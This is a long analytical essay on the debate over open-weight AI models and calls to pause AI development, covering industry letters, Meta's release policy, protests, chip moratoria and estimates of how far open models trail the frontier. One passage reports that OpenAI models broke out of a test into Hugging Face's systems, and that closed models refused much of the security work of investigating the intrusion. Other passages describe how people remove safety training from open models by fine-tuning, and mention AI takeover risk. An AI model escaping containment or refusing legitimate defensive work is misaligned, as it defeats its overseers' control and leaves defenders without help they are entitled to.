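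### Mozilla's joint statement

By autumn 2023 the dispute had largely moved on from the pause to regulation. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories included LeCun, Ng, two of the people who wrote LAION's petition, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and France's digital minister. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

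This is a good reply to anyone who wants a few closed companies to be the only ones developing AI. But the pause letter had asked those companies to stop, an option the joint statement does not discuss. The statement's signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models.

Advocates of open development mainly argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They usually cited open-source software, where any programmer can read the code, find a mistake and propose a correction. Model weights are harder to check because nobody wrote them and they can't be read like code. But outsiders can run experiments on an open model's inner workings that a closed model's interface doesn't allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*) that losing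 access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Openness helps people find flaws in a model more than it helps them fix those flaws. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the old copies remain, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep using it. Most open-weight developers also publish less than LAION asked for, because they withhold their training data.

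A pause would not stop this kind of research. People could keep examining every model already published, and would have longer to do it before the next generation arrived. The need for this research counts against a pause only if the most important flaws appear in models stronger than any that exist. That may well be true, but then the models that most need outside scrutiny are the ones whose developers know least about whether they are safe to publish.

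### Meta's policy on open releases

Mark Zuckerberg has been the argument's most powerful advocate, though his position has changed more than once. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* reports that early in 2024, about six months after the release of Llama 2, he announced that Meta would build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". That July, Meta released Llama 3.1 and described the largest version as the first open model to reach the frontier. In an essay that Time reported on, Zuckerberg wrote that open source would make the world safer as well as more prosperous.

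Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate misuse. Like Mozilla's signatories, he relied on outside scrutiny to guard against accidents. He argued that computing power would guard against misuse, because if everyone has models of the same generation, governments and large institutions can run them on far more chips than a criminal can, and so keep the criminal in check.

Zuckerberg's second argument works only while well-meaning institutions have much more computing power than everyone else. His case for safety therefore relies on concentrated computing power, although his case for openness condemns another kind of concentration. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that large actors are not all benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that AI-assisted attacks are a much greater danger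 to countries with young institutions and little money.

Zuckerberg also thought that closing models would not keep them from China, because most technology companies' security is too weak to prevent the theft of their weights. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that "his solution is to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg's claim also undercuts his own position, because advocates of a pause need it to argue for stopping training and not only publication.

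A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded about open release. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, and gave no rule for deciding which models to hold back.

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece of 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) again argued for broad access, this time with an exception for some risks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he thought that giving many people powerful AI would deal with many risks, including those to cybersecurity. For others, including biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on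 how to deploy advanced models.

According to Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, on 10 August. Meta also promised the weights of a version of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) described this as a return to open releases, and quoted Mark Zuckerberg as "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. Zuckerberg also said Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that releases met them.

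The exception for biology and the review before release are both concessions to people who want control before publication, but Zuckerberg made no concession on speed. In the essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, he wrote that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. This is a direct objection to pausing, but it concerns national rivalry and applies equally to closed models.

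### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

By then most of the American industry had publicly backed open weights. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best American ones. A week after Moonshot's announcement, technology companies issued an open letter defending open weights (Fortune, 2026). It appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026).

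*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts, is mostly about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, put pressure on prices, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

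On safety, the signatories first concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace or reverse the changes that others make. They then offer all three premises: a few closed models are "single points of failure" that intruders can breach and that can fail in ways outsiders can't detect; a broad community can find weaknesses and develop safeguards; and when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. The wording is more cautious than in 2023, since they say only that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety.

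They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. Zuckerberg took a harder line in August, telling governments to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

The list of signatories later grew to more than 250, including Amazon, Mozilla, Hugging Face and LMSYS, the group that announced Vicuna. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a surprise because it had been warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models and had spoken out against distillation. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

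The letter is about American leadership, and a company could sign it to oppose premature restrictions while still supporting others it considers timely. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", and had asked for a national framework to evaluate new models. But Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, interpreted the letter as opposing a possible ban on Chinese models, as did at least one company that signed it. If the Times was right, OpenAI was publicly supporting a campaign against restrictions that it privately wanted.

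The letter's signatories oppose limits on publishing models, but the letter does not address a pause, so they can still support limits on training stronger models. OpenAI apparently holds both positions. A few days after OpenAI signed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company's researchers had helped shape a petition for tools to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Mostaque had held the same two positions three years earlier.

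### Defence in biology and in cybersecurity

Whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers depends on how quickly a defence can reach the people who need it. Miotti raised this objection to Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, arguing that a virus can kill people within days, whereas a treatment may take years to reach them. Someone designing a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to identify it, develop a treatment or vaccine, test that on people, manufacture it and distribute it. AI may shorten the early steps, but it can't do much to speed up finding out whether a vaccine protects the people who received it. Giving both sides the same model therefore does not put them on equal terms, and the extra computing power that Zuckerberg's argument relied on helps least with the slowest steps.

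Software is the better case for openness. Once someone finds a weakness in a program, its developer can write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days. A model that finds weaknesses helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders can run it on their own systems before an attacker sees them. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and some old equipment never receives any. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would favour attackers.

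The best evidence for the letter's side came from the same month. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing open models. The paper reports that closed models refused much of the work of investigating the intrusion, and that an open-weight model helped complete it.

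This case shows that a defender can need a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict, but not that the model has to be available to everyone. The developer of a closed model could give vetted security teams a version that refuses less, but it would then decide who counts as a defender, and advocates of openness object to that kind of power. One incident also can't establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers, because it contains no information about how much the same model helps attackers. The Decoder noted that even Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks. If so, defenders who want the "comparable capabilities" promised in the letter may still have to buy them from a closed developer.

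The incident also supports the claim that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. But the intrusion came from a closed developer's models during testing, and publishing other weights would not have prevented it. An advocate of a pause could cite the incident as a reason to stop training such models until their developers can contain them.

The premise is therefore plausible for much of cybersecurity and weak for biology. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model can't release only the capabilities that help defenders, so a model with serious biological capabilities would need a separate justification, however useful it was to security teams. Zuckerberg's own exception for biological risks is consistent with this conclusion.

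### Commercial interests on both sides

Each side accuses the other, with some justification, of arguing for its own profits. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. It plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. Replit, a coding company that signed the letter and builds on other developers' models, told Forlini that it would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that his commitment to open source came from years of conflict with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone.

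OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public as cheaper Chinese models put pressure on their prices. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competitors. Zuckerberg had made a similar accusation against closed developers in 2024.

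These positions mostly fit the companies' business models, but there are exceptions. Google and OpenAI signed the letter despite selling mostly closed models, and Amodei opposed a ban on open models that would have removed some of Anthropic's competitors. Some supporters of openness also have nothing to sell. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, said it "unfortunately" had to agree with Zuckerberg about open source and decentralisation. LAION and the Future of Life Institute are both nonprofits, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether to pause. The disagreement would therefore look much the same if every company's testimony were excluded as biased.

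A company's interests are more useful for predicting what it will publish than for judging whether its arguments are sound. Meta released its strongest models while it was trying to make them the industry standard, and became more selective about what it released once it was trying to build superintelligence. It was free to stop, as are the companies that publish weights today.

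## Releases that cannot be recalled as a reason to pause

Even if Meta stopped publishing models, it could not recall the ones it had already published. Some advocates of slowing AI development considered this the main problem with open weights, and they protested at Meta's San Francisco office in autumn 2023.

### The protest at Meta

The protest took place on 29 September 2023, ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2. Its organiser, Holly Elmore, wanted Meta to stop publishing weights, which the protesters called "irreversible proliferation". In the press release, which insideHPC published as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore said that nobody can recall a released model "even if it becomes clear the model is unsafe". She wanted AI regulated like medicines or aircraft, which have to be safe before they reach the public. She also objected to Yann LeCun's view that good AI would keep bad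 AI in check.

According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, the protest went ahead, and other people saw openness as the only way to ensure trust in AI. People who already worried about AI also argued about the protest. On LessWrong, readers of the announcement, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation*, pointed out that Meta had also published a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training, so its users had no safeguards to remove. Another reader thought the protest had the wrong target, because giving models away looks generous to most people and attacking Meta for it might make the companies with more advanced closed models look better by comparison.

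The announcement also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, as *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*. A commenter disputed its claim that Meta's models "are fundamentally unsafe", arguing that existing Llama models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most AI safety researchers feared, and that after false alarms about them nobody would listen in five or ten years. The commenter suggested protesting against Meta's policy of publishing weights instead, because of what later models might be able to do. The organisers' side replied that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be worse. The commenter's argument has held up better, because it doesn't depend on showing that Llama 2 did much harm.

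Another commenter planned to attend despite being "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". The commenter thought one act of bioterrorism with a Meta model would probably outweigh all the good that had come from Meta's releases. A person can therefore accept that releases are irreversible and still oppose a pause.

Elmore, the organiser, moved from the message about weights to calling for a pause, partly for practical reasons. She wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the message about weights had been harder to get across than she expected, even to knowledgeable people. She found a pause easier to call for because it would address every kind of harm from AI and people could support it for different reasons. She expected to devote the next several events to it. Elmore later led PauseAI US, which is separate from the international group PauseAI. The two groups have since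 fallen out (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*).

### Safeguards, monitoring and copies

The argument behind the protest has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away.
2. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
3. Nobody can withdraw the copies.
4. Each release of a more capable model therefore permanently raises what anyone can do with AI.

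If a future model would be dangerous in those conditions, its developer has to keep it closed. If nobody can be sure of that, the developer shouldn't train it.

There is no longer much doubt that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard. Making one takes little money or expertise. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training in ways that standard tests often missed.

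Much of the case against releasing a capable open model would disappear if nobody could retrain it for harm. Researchers are trying to build models that resist retraining or never retain dangerous knowledge. Petropoulos and colleagues mention critics who say that, so far, these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against someone determined to bypass them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that no current method offers "hard guarantees", though several together can meaningfully reduce the risk.

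The developer of an open model has little more than the licence to control how people use it. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence forbade it. Legislators face the same difficulty. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a proposal to require that developers be able to shut down their models. It exempts open-weight models, which can't be shut down this way, so he thinks they get special treatment for being unsafe. Some monitoring of use is still possible for the very largest models, because they mostly run in commercial data centres.

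Hardly anyone disputes that copies of a released model are permanent, but people tend to overlook that the model can get better after its release. Cheap fine-tuning on worked solutions has taught older open models to reason through problems they could not solve when they came out. A developer's tests therefore measure what testers could get a model to do at the time, and they miss whatever anyone learns to get it to do later. This weakens any promise to publish only models that have passed a safety test.

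The fourth step applies only to models that can do something the available ones can't. A developer who publishes a slightly worse copy of an existing open model hasn't raised the level of capability available to the public.

### From withholding weights to stopping training

A developer can train a dangerous model and still do everything these four steps require by keeping it private, so the steps alone give no reason to stop training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, addressed this in comments to the NTIA, the US agency that was studying open weights. MIRI (2024) cited press reports that two models had leaked: LLaMA and a Mistral model that came close to GPT-4. It also argued that chips and training methods keep improving, so more developers will be able to train and share models as good as today's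 closed ones.

The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if no company ever leaked anything. A rule against publication works only while everyone who can train such a model obeys it, and the number of people who can train one keeps growing. Opponents of a pause also predict this growth, but they conclude that stopping is pointless, whereas MIRI concludes that governments have to control who can train these models.

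A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum two weeks before the protest dealt with the pause more directly. Its organisers invited eleven people, including Elmore and researchers from MIRI and several other groups. One argument for pausing early was that if a test finds dangerous abilities in a model, the developer has to stop anyway, but by then the model exists and could leak.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, worried about how a pause would end. He doubted that developers could prove their systems safe within decades, let alone six months. Meanwhile, the world would accumulate computing power that nobody was allowed to use for training. Lifting the pause could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities, which would be larger after a longer pause. Governments would foresee this and keep extending the pause.

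Barnett's objection is especially hard to answer when the case for a pause rests on irreversibility, because released weights will be as hard to recall in 2050 as they are now. Such a pause can end only when developers know how to make models that are safe in anyone's hands, or when societies can withstand the misuse of unsafe ones, and no advocate can say when either will happen.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, argued, among other objections, that a pause would limit safety researchers to testing their ideas on models no better than GPT-4. Someone whose concern is that releases cannot be recalled can reply that researchers could study a stronger model privately without publishing it. An advocate of a pause on training can't give this reply, because they don't want the stronger model to exist.

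### What PauseAI proposes

PauseAI's main proposal doesn't mention open weights, but its rules would cover them. PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty and an international agency whose approval would be required for large training runs and for the deployment of new models. Developers could deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The agency could later withdraw its approval of a closed model, but open weights can't be recalled once released, so a cautious agency would presumably approve very few open models.

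The proposal forbids training models more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. A model falls in this category if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would stay legal.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 had already exceeded that limit when PauseAI published this version of its proposal in October 2024. Meta had released the model eleven weeks earlier, in July, after training it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). That was almost four times the permitted amount. A pause could have stopped Meta from training a successor, but Llama 3.1 would have stayed in circulation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had drafted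 less strict model legislation. It would have required Meta to register Llama 3.1 in advance and run basic tests, with a full licence application required only at 10^26 operations.

PauseAI's rules are much stricter for small models. The proposal would require the agency's approval for training runs above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. The smallest LLaMA had almost seven billion. With a one-billion threshold, the agency would have to examine nearly every language model that a university or small company trains from scratch, most of which nobody considers dangerous.

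### Marginal risk

The main reply to these arguments is that critics should judge an open release by its marginal risk. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, developed this position in late 2023 and early 2024. They asked anyone who called open models dangerous to identify the threat, say how serious it already was and what defences existed, and then estimate how much worse open models would make it. Most of the research they reviewed skipped some of these steps.

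The US government came to much the same view in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency advised against immediate restrictions on open weights and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew. NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It added that future models might, especially those trained on confidential or specially selected data.

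NTIA also doubted restrictions would work. If other countries that can train such models kept publishing them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. A size limit would miss some of the worst existing harms, because people make sexual images of children with models far smaller than the ten-billion-parameter minimum in the agency's definition of a powerful model. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, went further in its comments to the agency. It compared open models to encryption, another technology with good and bad uses, and said restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk.

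People who disagreed about much else could accept the marginal-risk test. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment brought together experts from AI companies, universities and campaign groups. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), had 18 signatories and came out on 23 July, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. The signatories agreed that the harm from an open release can be irrevocable, but knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have. They called this judgement tentative, and wanted developers to slow down before opening frontier models, for instance by giving access to a few groups first.

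For the models of 2023 and 2024, I see no good answer to this reply.

Nobody has produced evidence that it is wrong about them. It is less reliable for a long series of releases, because the answer depends on what each new model is compared with.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and found it no more dangerous than existing models, as Petropoulos and colleagues describe. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Each of these releases became part of the baseline for judging the next. If developers may publish any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, ten releases that each add 5% will raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although every one of them passed. Using a fixed baseline, such as the world before any open model could give useful help, would avoid this,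 but it would also count risks created by the first nine developers against the tenth.

### What has changed since 2024

The agency's finding about weapons soon stopped being true of the best closed models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not found that the model could do this, and the safeguards on a closed model may well be enough. But open models were only months behind, and anyone can remove their safeguards.

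The evidence of actual harm has changed much less. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that experts broadly expected future models to significantly help motivated people with average expertise, in areas from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but were not reassured, because no one was systematically checking when open models crossed a dangerous threshold.

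*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released* estimates that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes rather than a forecast for a typical year, so a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills ten million people would produce the same figure. The estimate is a personal judgement, and small changes to a probability like this would change it a lot.

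The same post also gives a reason to tolerate open releases. Its author worries less about misuse than about AI systems taking control from humanity, which could kill almost everyone, and thinks open weights may make this less likely by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Someone who accepts the whole irrevocability argument may therefore still hesitate to act on it, if accepting a smaller risk from misuse somewhat reduces a larger one. How much open weights help safety research thus matters to advocates of a pause, most of whom also fear a takeover more than misuse.

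Few of the people who issue the warnings want to ban open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Dario Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI for overlooking open models, but its author does not favour regulating them yet. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights as a category. He wanted rigorous tests before release and tighter control of powerful chips. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked who was leading the campaign against open models and got the answer "Nobody's admitted to it."

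### From weights to chips

By February 2026 some advocates of a pause had given up on controlling models and were calling for a moratorium on hardware. They argued that open models catch up quickly, and that however careful the leading companies are, their safeguards protect the public only until an open model has the same abilities. Governments can't stop this by controlling knowledge, because papers, code and data spread too easily, and they would struggle to find every data centre. But a factory for advanced chips costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build, and is very hard to hide.

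The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on a few companies. According to PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, only TSMC in Taiwan can manufacture those chips, and only Nvidia designs the best ones for AI. The last claim is out of date, since Google and others now design competitive chips, but ASML and TSMC still dominate their fields. A hardware moratorium would work through these two companies to halt the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Governments would then not need to find each developer, open or closed, or persuade it to stop.

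Supporters of the moratorium expect it to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession, because the chips used for AI also run weather models, medical imaging and scientific simulations. They think a later halt would cost even more, because the economy depends more on AI every year.

The moratorium also partly reduces the risk of the sudden jump that worries Barnett. If factories stop making AI chips, unused computing power doesn't accumulate, and governments can restart production gradually. But researchers would still find better training methods during the halt and could apply them all at once when it ended.

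A bigger weakness of halting chip production is the number of chips that already exist. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and reaches perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, PauseAI's limit of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a developer with 10,000 H100s could reach it in a month. The leading companies already have many times that number. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, then after five years about 300 H100s could train an equally capable model in a month. A halt to production can prevent training runs much larger than today's, but it can't stop the most advanced models from improving.

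MIRI's plans deal with this by controlling existing chips as well. Its 2025 paper on how to halt AI lists the necessary tools, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises (Clark, in *Import AI 421*). Governments would track chips, move them into a few registered data centres, and inspect and monitor those continuously. They would watch for new chip factories and be able to shut down existing ones. They might also require hardware that can run models but not train them. The list also includes limits on releasing powerful open-weight models, better protection against theft, and research into models that nobody can fine-tune, which developers could then distribute more widely.

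Clark, whose company would be among the first stopped by such a system, agreed that society should be able to halt AI development and that it currently can't. MIRI's researchers want governments to start tracking chips soon, because tracking gets harder as the number of chips grows.

In a 2025 talk on a treaty along these lines, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI admitted that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous uses of chips from harmless ones. MIRI's leaders nonetheless oppose starting with something milder. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers preparing to halt AI research without halting it yet, but advises against this because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

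PauseAI acknowledges that chip controls won't be enough forever. It expects that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on ordinary computers. It therefore suggests that governments consider limiting improvements to computer hardware and banning the publication of more efficient training methods.

A ban on publishing methods would face serious legal trouble in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. Classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts rarely allow. Requiring permission for an open release would raise a similar problem. Limits on chips avoid most of this because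 chips aren't speech. But as training methods improve, limiting chips achieves less by itself, and a lasting pause would depend more on the secrecy rules that courts are most likely to strike down.

### What chip limits leave alone

For future frontier training, chip controls are a good answer to the infeasibility argument. A developer in any country needs a great many chips to train a much stronger model, and a few governments could block access to them. It is uncertain whether those governments would agree to do so, and whether China could make enough chips of its own.

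Controlling chips has almost no effect on what people do with models that are already public. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA in a day on eight A100 chips. Even at each chip's theoretical maximum of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, the job would have taken about 2 × 10^20 operations, less than one forty-thousandth of PauseAI's limit. A rule that covered fine-tuning on this scale would have to cover individual gaming computers.

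People can also get more out of a model without training it. Tan noted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI's plan dates from a time when developers improved AI mainly through bigger training runs, and that gains increasingly come from using more computing power when a model answers a question. A limit on training doesn't prevent these gains. A limit on chips restricts them somewhat, since longer answers need more hardware, and close supervision of data centres could restrict use of the largest open models. Such supervision would do little about smaller models that run on a single machine.

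The value of a chip limit depends on which models are already public when it begins. The limit could delay the first public model that could help an amateur make a pathogen for years, but if one has already been published, it would only delay that model's successors. Advocates who accept the irrevocability argument therefore want chip controls soon.

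## How far open models trail the leaders, and how long a pause could last

A pause that binds only the leading companies keeps a new ability out of public hands until an open developer catches up. The argument that a pause is infeasible depends on this happening soon. Since 2024, about ten groups and individuals have estimated how long it would take, with results ranging from roughly two months to a year. The estimates differ mostly because these groups and individuals chose to measure different things.

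### Ways to measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to match scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 64 days when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

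The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and by 3 December it had grown to 93 days. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and the lag measured to that date is only 52 days.

All three figures cover only released models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leaders stopped training, their unreleased models would be part of their lead, though Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too.

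No single test works for long, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models solve nearly all of an easy one. SemiAnalysis uses different benchmarks for different eras, while others combine many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. On the scale in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would, with 400 more points, solve it about ten times in eleven.

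Epoch AI has a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with wide error margins. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 158.2. Both scores fall inside that range, so on this evidence alone K2.6 could have been eight months behind OpenAI or level with it. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike, in which case comparisons between them are more reliable than these ranges suggest.

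An index of general ability can also miss the particular skill people worry about. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to someone with ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, so a good result doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measures the lag with the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

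METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task, measured in human working time, a model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fits separate trends to METR's results for open and closed models.

The last kind of estimate is informed judgement. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, gave his estimate in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written within days of the model's announcement.

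| Date | Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Individual benchmarks and training computation | About a year |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 months on average |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | Other groups' data on general ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | A suite of benchmarks, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
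| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Lambert's judgement | 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | An index by the testing company Artificial Analysis | 3 months |

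Open developers closed some of the gap, but by less than the nine months in a single year that Epoch AI's first two figures suggest, because part of the drop comes from the switch to a composite index. It is safer to compare estimates made by the same group with the same method. AISI's figure for cybersecurity fell by about a third between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly.

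### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, could be cited as evidence that open models had nearly caught up or that they were most of a year behind, depending on the method of comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches scores much as Raschka does, put it 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. AISI put it 5 months behind on short cybersecurity tasks, but found that on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which had not been the best at hacking even then. CAISI estimated that it was about 8 months behind overall.

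Longer tasks tend to widen the gap. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, was 4 months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on The Last Ones. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks like this one to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The same thing happens outside cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 jobs from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. The best closed models did well on clearly defined jobs and badly on open-ended ones, while the open models struggled with both.

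Public tests also make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or its questions can end up in the training data. In another Interconnects post, Lambert presumes that Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders. He thinks it would be naive to explain their success that way, but he notes that open models were very far behind on two unusual tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

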